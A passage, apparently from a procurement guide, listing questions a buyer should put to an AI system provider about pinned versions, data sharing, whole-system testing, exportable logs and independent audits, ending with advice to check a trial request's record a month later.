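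- Does a pinned version fix the instructions, filters and routing rules as well as the models, and for how long?
- Which companies receive our data, and will you tell us before that list changes?
- Did you test this whole system, including its fallbacks, or only the models in it?
- Can we export the messages between components in readable form, and how long do you keep them?
- Can an auditor we choose rerun one of our requests with a single component changed?
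- Which of these promises depend on a supplier you do not control?

The buyer should also send one request during the trial period and, a month later, ask the provider to produce the complete record of how the system answered it.
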